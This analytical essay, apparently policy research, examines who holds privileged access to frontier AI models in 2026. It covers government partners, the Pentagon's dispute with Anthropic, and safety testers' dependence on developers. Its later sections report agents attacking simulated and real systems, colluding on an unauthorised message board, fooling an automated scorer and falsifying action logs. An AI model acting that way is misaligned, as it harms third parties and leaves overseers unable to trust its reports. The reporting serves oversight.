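The two sides also disagree less about emergency powers than their argument about licensing suggests. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant that power temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

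### Evidence from tariff exclusions

Tariff exclusions from Trump's first term give some idea of how an administration uses this kind of discretion. The United States put tariffs on many Chinese goods and let importers apply for exclusions. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas, found that companies that had given to Republicans were more likely to win an exclusion, and those that had given to Democrats were less likely.

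The study is serious evidence that political loyalty can influence who receives a discretionary benefit. Donors may differ from other applicants in ways that are hard to measure, such as how well their lawyers prepare an application. But such differences are a less convincing explanation for the results because the effects were opposite for the two parties, and good lawyers should help Democratic donors too.

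The comparison with AI access holds only in part. Trade officials decided on applications that importers had filed themselves, whereas trusted partners come from developers' customer lists. Officials may therefore never consider a Republican donor that buys nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic. They may also be more reluctant to do favours when a mistake could give a hacking tool to someone who would misuse it. But the trade office had written criteria and the partner list has none that anyone can check, so favouritism would be easier with the list.

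The tariff case also suggests that publishing criteria is not enough to prevent favouritism. But in that case, a public record of who had applied and who had succeeded let researchers look for a pattern. Nobody can do the same for trusted partners. Even if a court released the 28 messages, they would identify only the organisations that officials had cleared. Researchers would also need the customer lists to see which organisations officials had turned down.

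### Who has asked for rules

Most of the public demands have come from people and groups not known to be on the list. Protect Democracy and the coalition of left- and right-wing groups that Stan describes want the framework published. Several senators have written to the administration asking for information. The Center for American Progress wants hearings and a statute.

Some businesses outside the list have joined them. Tom Chavez, a founding partner of the startup studio super{set}, supported the lawsuit in a sworn statement (Chavez (2026), in *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*). He took no position on how strict AI policy should be, but argued that secret rules favour established companies because startups have no government-relations departments. One of super{set}'s new products sends each task to the most suitable frontier model, and it cannot work well if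 models appear and disappear under rules its makers can't read. Chavez's earlier companies had operated under demanding privacy laws, and some existed because those laws had given customers problems to solve. The head of Legion LegalTech, which had sued over the June ban, also supported disclosure (Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*).

These business owners are the excluded firms that Stigler and Pierson would expect to protest the most, but rather than simply demand admission, they asked a court to make the government explain itself. An explanation would help oversight even if the owners never got early access. By contrast, reports of the September scramble describe companies that wanted a place on the list, and a company can seek one more quietly by contacting an agency than by asking for a hearing.

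The developers are harder to classify. An OpenAI executive told Politico in June that the company would press for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, according to Just Security. Mandatory evaluations would constrain developers more than the voluntary framework does, though OpenAI could afford them more easily than a small rival could. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico, noted that by the end of June sudden policy changes had left some in the industry longing for Biden-style regulation. The White House's unpredictable use of its discretion may have created more business support for a statute than any campaign by safety advocates.

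No organisation has publicly called for or opposed published criteria, hearings or a law while identifying itself as a trusted partner. Fear of removal, satisfaction with the system, or indifference to a lead that may last only two weeks could each explain this silence. Former partners would be the best to ask, since they have already lost their place and have less reason to be careful.

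## US security agencies as privileged users

The NSA's director decides which new models the June executive order covers, and the NSA has reportedly used Mythos since at least April 2026. An agency that both oversees developers and relies on their products might resist limits on how it uses a model, and might also be lenient with the developer that supplies it. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, spent most of 2026 fighting Anthropic over limits on use, and that dispute offers some evidence on both possibilities.

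### The terms agencies already had

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon got Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. By January 2026, Claude Gov's terms had fewer restrictions than the public's and allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. An automated monitor scored them for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The Pentagon therefore had unusually unrestricted access a year before Project Glasswing began.

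Anthropic's terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon accepted them for about two years, and in that time it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work and awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

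In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

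The Pentagon argued partly on democratic grounds that a supplier should not be able to overrule Congress and elected officials, who decide what the armed forces may do. Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael also raised a practical worry. He said Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition, which would be hard during a battle.

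Amodei replied that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would permit too much. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself. Anthropic is well placed to judge Claude's reliability, but it has a weaker claim to decide how much surveillance Americans should accept. Its prohibition at least filled a gap until Congress did so.

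Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was therefore treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

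### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth's formal designation on March 3 relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. The federal district court in California and the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached opposite results.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement statute, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
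| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Urgency justified a hearing afterwards |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |

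The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic could interfere with the military's systems. Judge Rita Lin in California found that the company could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The D.C. Circuit majority answered that the Pentagon needs new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Each new version gives Anthropic another chance to shape how Claude behaves. The majority had a point about updates, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it, and the government did not explain in its record why those tests would miss a hidden restriction.

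Lin had strong evidence on motive. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". People do not usually negotiate a contract with a company they suspect of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is also plausible, since Anthropic had advocated AI regulation for years and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term.

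Both explanations matter for oversight because, under either one, the Pentagon used a power over suppliers to punish Anthropic for limiting the Pentagon's own conduct. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, argued that Congress had not meant the 2018 law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of such limits. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

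The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear it, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stands. Lin's order permanently blocks the wider measures but leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

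### The NSA's use of Mythos

Lin had suspended the wider measures on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. For the rest of the spring, Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon. Later in April, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview anyway. It cited two unnamed sources, one of whom said use was spreading within the Pentagon. The NSA did not respond to Axios' questions.

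Later accounts add detail, though most of it also comes from anonymous sources. According to Ferreira's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026), the Financial Times reported in June that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA and that the agency was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. TechNews' *英媒：Anthropic 告五角大廈卻替美國安局部署網攻 AI* (2026) notes that the Financial Times story relied on two unnamed people.

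The best on-the-record evidence comes from Senator Mark Warner, who told a Senate hearing on June 11 that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to the head of the NSA. An unnamed official then confirmed to the Associated Press that Mythos had found flaws in classified systems (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The NSA declined to comment. Warner's statement is good evidence that the government tested Mythos on its own networks, but it does not establish that the NSA used Mythos against foreign networks.

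Users inside the Pentagon may have had permission for what looked in April like a way around their own department's restriction. The Pentagon had given its offices 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products, so some continued use was allowed, although taking up a new model is an odd way to phase out a supplier. The NSA also had permission to use versions of Mythos experimentally, according to unnamed sources in an August New York Times report summarised by Antipov (2026) in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*. If they were right, the NSA's use was an authorised exception to the restriction.

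Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic. So the Pentagon was arguing that it could not trust the company while the NSA, one of its most sensitive agencies, reportedly relied on the company's strongest model. The NSA may have found Anthropic's terms easier to accept than other parts of the military did, because the terms for defence users already allowed offensive hacking.

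### Requests from civilian agencies

Lin had suspended the ban for civilian agencies, so they did not need to evade it. Several wrote to the Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates policy across agencies, to ask whether they could use Mythos, and the office replied that it was looking into the matter. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, an unnamed official said that "every agency except War" wanted to use Anthropic. The official gave the example of the Department of Energy, which worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid and has little interest in autonomous weapons.

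Another unnamed official told Axios that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government" and was succeeding, which is a hostile description of building a constituency. The agencies' interest seems to have been real. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they were still clamouring for Mythos in June, while the White House gave them no guidance. But wanting a product and asking whether it is allowed falls well short of organising to protect its maker, and no agency publicly opposed the designation.

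The agencies may have helped Anthropic without trying to. Lin cited the government's discussions about Mythos as a reason to doubt that officials really feared sabotage, and noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain the contradiction. Users inside a government can weaken a restriction by acting as if they do not believe in it. Such doubts did not help Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, where the judges asked what the company could do to its models, not whether officials were sincere.

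### Whether cheap access creates dependence

AI companies had been trying to win over federal users since 2025. In August of that year, Anthropic made a deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, to offer Claude to all three branches. Such offers were nearly free. A company can afford to give its product away if customers later find it hard to leave because of the set-up costs and learned skills that Pierson described.

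Trump's order of February 27 tested this about six months later, and civilian agencies quickly moved away from Claude. GSA removed Claude from its shared platform and the federal personnel office blocked it the same day. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff to identify which tasks depended on Claude and look for alternatives. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

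The speed of compliance is an imperfect measure of dependence, because officials had to obey a presidential order however disruptive that was. Still, if Claude had become essential to these agencies, at least some would probably have asked for more time. Renewals at full price would be a better test than sign-ups, because an agency that pays full price after a nearly free trial has shown that it values the product.

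The military found it harder to stop using Anthropic's products. In mid-July, the Air Force told large contractors to remove them from weapons and command software by September 1, but a month later it said they did not have to remove anything yet. By August, however, the military said it had almost completely replaced Claude Gov. It had also stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven, a system that helps analysts choose targets for air strikes. These details come from Antipov, who also reports that an unnamed former senior official compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament".

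Agencies therefore seem to have depended more on a hacking model they had had for a few months than on the assistant they had used for two years. Scarcity contributed more to that dependence than habit and training did. The dependence could disappear as quickly as it formed, because the NSA would need Anthropic much less if OpenAI's security models could do the same work. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic in February partly because, as he pointed out, he had many other vendors.

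Anthropic had more to lose than its customers. It feared that the measures would cost it at least half, and possibly all, of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. A developer in that position is more likely to soften its terms for the government than to expect leniency in return.

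The users who did organise were mostly contractors. TechNet and three other technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did groups as varied as retired military officers, civil liberties organisations and Catholic theologians. In California, contractors' associations described cancelled contracts and said their members feared the government could do the same to them without any findings or process. Some of these companies had a stake in keeping Claude, so they come closer to a constituency than the agencies do. But they were opposing a penalty that one court has since found unlawful, which is weak evidence that they would oppose a safety rule.

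### Resisting limits on use

The dispute is good evidence that a powerful user will resist limits on what it does with a model, but it is less clear that privileged access caused the resistance. Hegseth's January policy applied to every AI supplier, including any the Pentagon had not yet used. Access gave the department a specific contract to fight over, but it already held its views about who should control the military before that contract.

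Access did change the department's leverage, because a buyer can put its demands in a contract. Tillipman describes how far such terms can reach. Under NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued in June, defence and intelligence agencies must end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of acting against the memorandum's AI policies. The memorandum also covers subcontractors. The Department of Energy has a clause on "unbiased AI" that applies to subcontractors at every level, and a company that breaks it may lose the contract. GSA has also proposed government-wide terms for AI contracts.

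These terms are a form of oversight, but they protect the buyer. A contract can require a model to answer every lawful request from an agency without letting anyone outside the agency find out what those requests were. If every supplier accepts "any lawful use", the remaining checks on the agencies' conduct are the law, Congress, the courts and the agencies' own inspectors. Most people would expect a democracy to control its army this way, but it works well only if the law has kept up with what the technology can do.

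### Going easy on the developer

There is much less evidence that reliance on Anthropic made the government lenient. The Pentagon blacklisted the company while using its models, and the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June when the NSA was reportedly among Anthropic's most important users. Parts of the NSA itself lost Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

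The NSA, a heavy user, reportedly pushed for stricter control of its supplier's sales through export controls before Fable came out. It may have wanted to keep a hacking tool away from foreign rivals, or it may simply have been worried about the tool.

The blacklisting is limited counter-evidence because it punished Anthropic for having too many restrictions. It provides little evidence of whether the Pentagon would act against a developer whose models were unsafe but did what the Pentagon wanted. The June ban is more relevant because it concerned a reported weakness in a model's safeguards. Neither dispute shows what leniency would look like, which might be an agency keeping quiet about a dangerous fault in a model so it could continue using it, or opposing a pause that would interrupt its own operations.

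The executive order gives the NSA mixed incentives. Declaring a model "covered" can give the government early access to it, so the agency has a reason to apply the label broadly. It has less reason to recommend holding back a model that its staff are waiting for. Because the tests are classified, outsiders would have trouble noticing if these incentives influenced the agency's decisions.

The Commerce Department, which signed the export order in June, had less to lose from a shutdown than the NSA did. Dividing power among agencies gives some protection against leniency, as long as at least one agency with the authority to act does not need the model. The NSA's role under the executive order weakens that protection.

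## Safety testers who depend on early access

Safety testers want new models only to examine them, while the NSA wants them for its own operations. Testers depend on developers even more than the NSA does, because without early access they can't find any problems before a model is released. Their reports are also part of oversight, so testers could weaken it without lobbying anyone.

### Who tests, and on what terms

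The US government's main public tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and it can test them in classified settings. NIST expects the work to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so developers appear free to ignore the findings. NIST announced no duty to publish them.

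The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the science ministry, so taxpayers fund it, as they do CAISI. It describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It also has a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft.

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Most of its funding comes from donations, including some from AISI, and it earns a little from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from developers.

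METR can get more access than a customer does. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess their internal agents over one month. It tested their most capable internal models and could read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. Each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR said the companies had no editorial control. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)).

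METR also keeps some information confidential from its own staff. Its policy has six levels of protection (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects trade secrets, but colleagues who might challenge a cautious conclusion may not know about the test.

Because these arrangements are voluntary, a developer can presumably end them. A developer would take the greatest risk by ending one with CAISI, because CAISI's parent department issued the June export order. CAISI's own government is probably a greater threat to it than developers are, especially since CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. AISI is also backed by a government, but one without comparable power over American companies. METR has neither government backing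 nor such power, so the worry about dependence applies most strongly to it.

### What dependence could do

A tester that needs a developer's goodwill might describe a serious fault in mild terms or avoid a question the developer would rather leave unanswered. It might also oppose a law that gave every qualified evaluator access, because rivals could then do the same work.

An honest tester who thinks a company is reckless could still soften a sentence in a report to secure access to the next model. This pressure differs from bribery, in which a developer pays for a favourable finding, and from shared ideology, in which the tester already agrees with the developer, and each problem needs a different remedy. METR's refusal of company money guards against bribery but does not remove its dependence on access. Guaranteed access would reduce the fear of exclusion, but it would not change the mind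 of a tester who already agrees with the developer.

A developer also takes a risk if it shuts out a respected tester after a critical report, because people may suspect it is hiding something. A tester caught protecting a developer would lose the credibility that makes its approval valuable. These pressures encourage honesty most when the public can see that a test took place, and are much weaker when the developer never commissions one.

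### AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, several models attacked real systems during security tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examines whether OpenAI's model would do the same when asked only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI gave AISI access before the public release, and AISI ran the tests with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. Another AI system simulated the environment, so Astra could not reach a real target.

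A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people build on. Astra completed such an attack against simulated open-source projects outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though on a smaller set of tests (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). When AISI told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, attacks in the ten scenarios most likely to trigger them fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. AISI cautioned that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

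AISI does not appear to have softened its findings. It put the attacks in the title and compared Astra unfavourably with OpenAI's earlier models, which a tester anxious to please would probably have avoided. The caveat about simulation is standard scientific practice, and the test with clearer instructions helps OpenAI and its customers as much as it excuses the model's behaviour.

OpenAI did not visibly retaliate either. On December 1, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave results for OpenAI's next model, which AISI had also tested without its safeguards. AISI therefore seems to have kept its access after a damaging report, at least for two months and with one developer.

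AISI had published uncomfortable findings before, including some about itself. In August, it disclosed that agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations during a test of seven models over 122 runs. It documented 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI pointed out that the models had reduced safeguards and that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use, but it also called for more collaboration with outside evaluators.

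### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26.

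OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the investigators found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records examined contained small successful falsifications.

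The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists much of what the agreement left out.

| | Open to the investigators | Closed to them |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 26 to July 13, with nearly all evidence from July 7 on | Message boards during training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13 |
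| Subject | The agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation | How well safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes |
| Evidence | About 1,300 records of agents' work, with their reasoning | The internal model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI had locked away |

METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits on this investigation, largely because there was too much material for three people to read. The credits therefore look more like a research expense than a bribe, but they show how much an outside investigator may need from the company it is investigating.

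OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the public one to thirty verbatim quotations. METR stated that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. That statement is a useful safeguard, because METR could have withheld it if OpenAI had cut too much.

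METR acknowledged in a footnote that it relies on good relationships with companies. It knew that a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting investigators again, and wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. The footnote is the best direct evidence that dependence affects testers. METR's candour makes it easier to believe that the effect was limited, but readers cannot check which sentences changed as a result.

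METR's investigation is also weaker evidence of independence than AISI's report, because it added detail to a known embarrassment, whereas AISI reported a problem with a new product. OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in, and had described the message board at a security conference three weeks earlier.

### What published reports cannot reveal

A tester afraid of losing access should publish fewer damaging reports, so each one that appears is evidence that the tester who published it is independent. Suppose an independent tester publishes 60% of the serious faults it finds and a fearful one publishes 20%. If a tester is equally likely to be either at first, the odds that it is independent rise to three to one after it publishes a serious fault, and to nine to one after it publishes a second, unrelated one.

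But a tester that was not allowed to examine an event would publish nothing about it, whether the tester was independent or fearful. METR's report could not have established whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, however willing METR was to criticize OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking Hugging Face, which makes the excluded questions about safeguards some of the most important.

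Other incidents can stay hidden for the same reason. In September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about another incident, involving a hijacked German wiki. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said it had refused to answer (Fortune (2026)). The Commission did not have to rely on OpenAI's goodwill, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most serious within two.

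Counting critical reports is therefore a much better way to detect softened findings than avoided questions. To detect avoidance, outsiders would need to know what testers asked to study and which requests developers refused. METR and Greenblatt's list of exclusions is a good start, but it covers only one investigation. CAISI's evaluations are harder to judge, because some take place in classified settings and a missing report could mean a clean result, a secret result or no test.

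Open-weight models offer a partial comparison, because no developer can revoke a tester's access to them. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. If the two institutes consistently wrote more harshly about open models than about closed ones with the same faults, dependence on developers for access would be a plausible cause. Dislike of Chinese competitors could also explain the difference, so the comparison would work best with American or European open models.

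### A right of access

Testers have asked for firmer access, mostly through commitments from companies. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR called for outside evaluators with "formal arrangements and access commitments" and admitted it did not yet have any. After the Hugging Face attack, it urged companies to log misbehaviour by AI agents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the investigations (The Decoder).

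METR has an interest in the commitments it supports, because it would probably be asked to do some of the work. But commitments to outside evaluators in general would also help its rivals, so METR's support for them is evidence against the idea that it wants to keep access for itself. Its contract with the AI Office may even give it a small interest in stronger European oversight.

Companies may be more helpful when access is voluntary. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when their data proved incomplete, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted records. A company that resented a law requiring access might supply only what the law required. But METR drafted cautiously because it feared that companies would stop inviting investigators, and that fear would largely disappear if investigators didn't need an invitation. A statute such as Senator Mark Warner's proposed access mandate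 could therefore make reports blunter, even if it made companies less helpful.

Companies usually object that outside evaluators might expose trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, answers that evaluators already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Her comparison shows that confidentiality and inspection can coexist, though an AI developer may release several models in the time it takes to certify one aircraft.

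In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, independently assess models under the June executive order. These centres do not need developers' money, so the plan would make testers less dependent on the companies. However, the centres rely on contracts with defence agencies, and one of those agencies, the NSA, decides which models the order covers. Testers would therefore depend more on the officials whose judgement they were supposed to check.

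### Protection for uninvited testers

Researchers without an agreement can still test public models. A developer cannot threaten them with the loss of early access, but it can close their accounts or sue them. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' rules against misuse also deter honest safety research, because testing whether a model will do something dangerous often means asking it to. More than 100 researchers and other experts signed an open letter in support.

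Under the proposal, developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who acted in good faith and disclosed flaws responsibly, and would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Companies already had programs that gave selected researchers access, but Longpre and colleagues considered these programs a poor substitute, partly because they were not independent of the companies' interests. They wanted bodies such as universities to help decide who counted as a genuine researcher, so that developers would not choose their own critics.

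An attempt to get similar protection through copyright law failed. American law generally forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, and supporters of AI research asked for an exemption. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against it, mainly because it thought the obstacles to research came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from the copyright rule. Researchers still depended on the companies' permission.

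Since then, researchers have relied largely on voluntary promises for protection. In early 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting software flaws, published a standard commitment not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, but it binds only the firms that adopt it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's verification programs cover some of the same work, but the developer can revoke a researcher's access at its discretion, as it can an invited tester's.

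A broad legal shield for researchers could also protect criminals who claim to be researchers. Requiring registration and prompt, private disclosure of flaws would remove much of that risk, since criminals rarely want to do either. The shield would act as a check on invited testers as well as developers, because testers would be less tempted to play down a fault that any outsider could soon find and publish. Amazon's researchers did something similar with Fable 5, though Amazon, as a major investor in Anthropic, had less to fear from the company than a graduate student would.

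Even complete legal protection would not have let outsiders examine the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had never released it.

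## Business customers and the fights over binding rules

Business customers, who buy their access to frontier models, far outnumber invited partners, agencies and testers, and many already employ lobbyists, so they could form a much larger coalition than Glasswing's members. But anyone can buy most of their privileges, and a law can cost them money without affecting their access.

### What large customers get

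Large customers can reserve computing capacity, raise their usage limits and negotiate over data storage. Some can also keep an old model for longer. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, so it advises customers not to build essential services on them unless they can switch quickly. When OpenAI shuts down a model, some developers may be able to keep using it by arranging dedicated capacity, which helps a company that has spent months testing a product with one model and does not want to repeat the work with another.

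OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it typically signs custom contracts with large partners to make sure they follow its terms and use its models safely. A contract gives a partner more certainty than a place on an access list, but it can also specify when the supplier may end it.

These privileges are less worth defending than vetted access because a customer's rivals can buy them too. If one bank reserves capacity, another can usually do the same the following week. Unlike Stigler's oil quotas, an enterprise contract keeps almost nobody out. Reserved capacity is most like a quota when computing power is scarce, because one firm's reservation then leaves less for others.

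An ordinary customer also has less to lose from a safety rule than a trusted partner does. Suppose two insurers each expect a new model to save them $1 million a month, and a law delays its release by 45 days. Each loses about $1.5 million in savings, but neither falls behind the other, and in a competitive market much of the saving would have gone to policyholders anyway. If one insurer were a trusted partner and the law ended its head start, it would also lose its lead over the other. Customers that compete with foreign firms might still object to the delay because it would slow them down, even though they have no privileged access to protect.

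### Cursor's dispute with OpenAI

On August 28, 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a widely used tool for writing software with AI. SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor two weeks earlier. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI chose November 12 as the cut-off date, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said Cursor would not get future models such as Astra.

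OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, would obey its terms. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX now owns, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI had other reasons to be wary, since Musk had sued it and lost, and Cursor had released the model Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI division in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Cursor was therefore both a customer of OpenAI and part of a competitor.

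The cut-off never happened, as OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on December 2, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers all GPT-6 models, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections over the use of its models and their outputs. It has not disclosed them, but limits on using its answers to train Grok would be an obvious demand.

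The cut-off would have ended Cursor's right to build OpenAI's models deeply into its product, but Cursor's users could still have paid for the models directly. OpenAI told them they could enter the key to their own OpenAI account, install its coding assistant inside Cursor, or connect through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock. Their own key would have worked for chat and for agents on their own computers, but not for autocomplete or cloud agents.

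Cursor also had other suppliers, and said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of its user traffic. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it planned to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, as Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less", but Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell was already talking to OpenAI about a solution.

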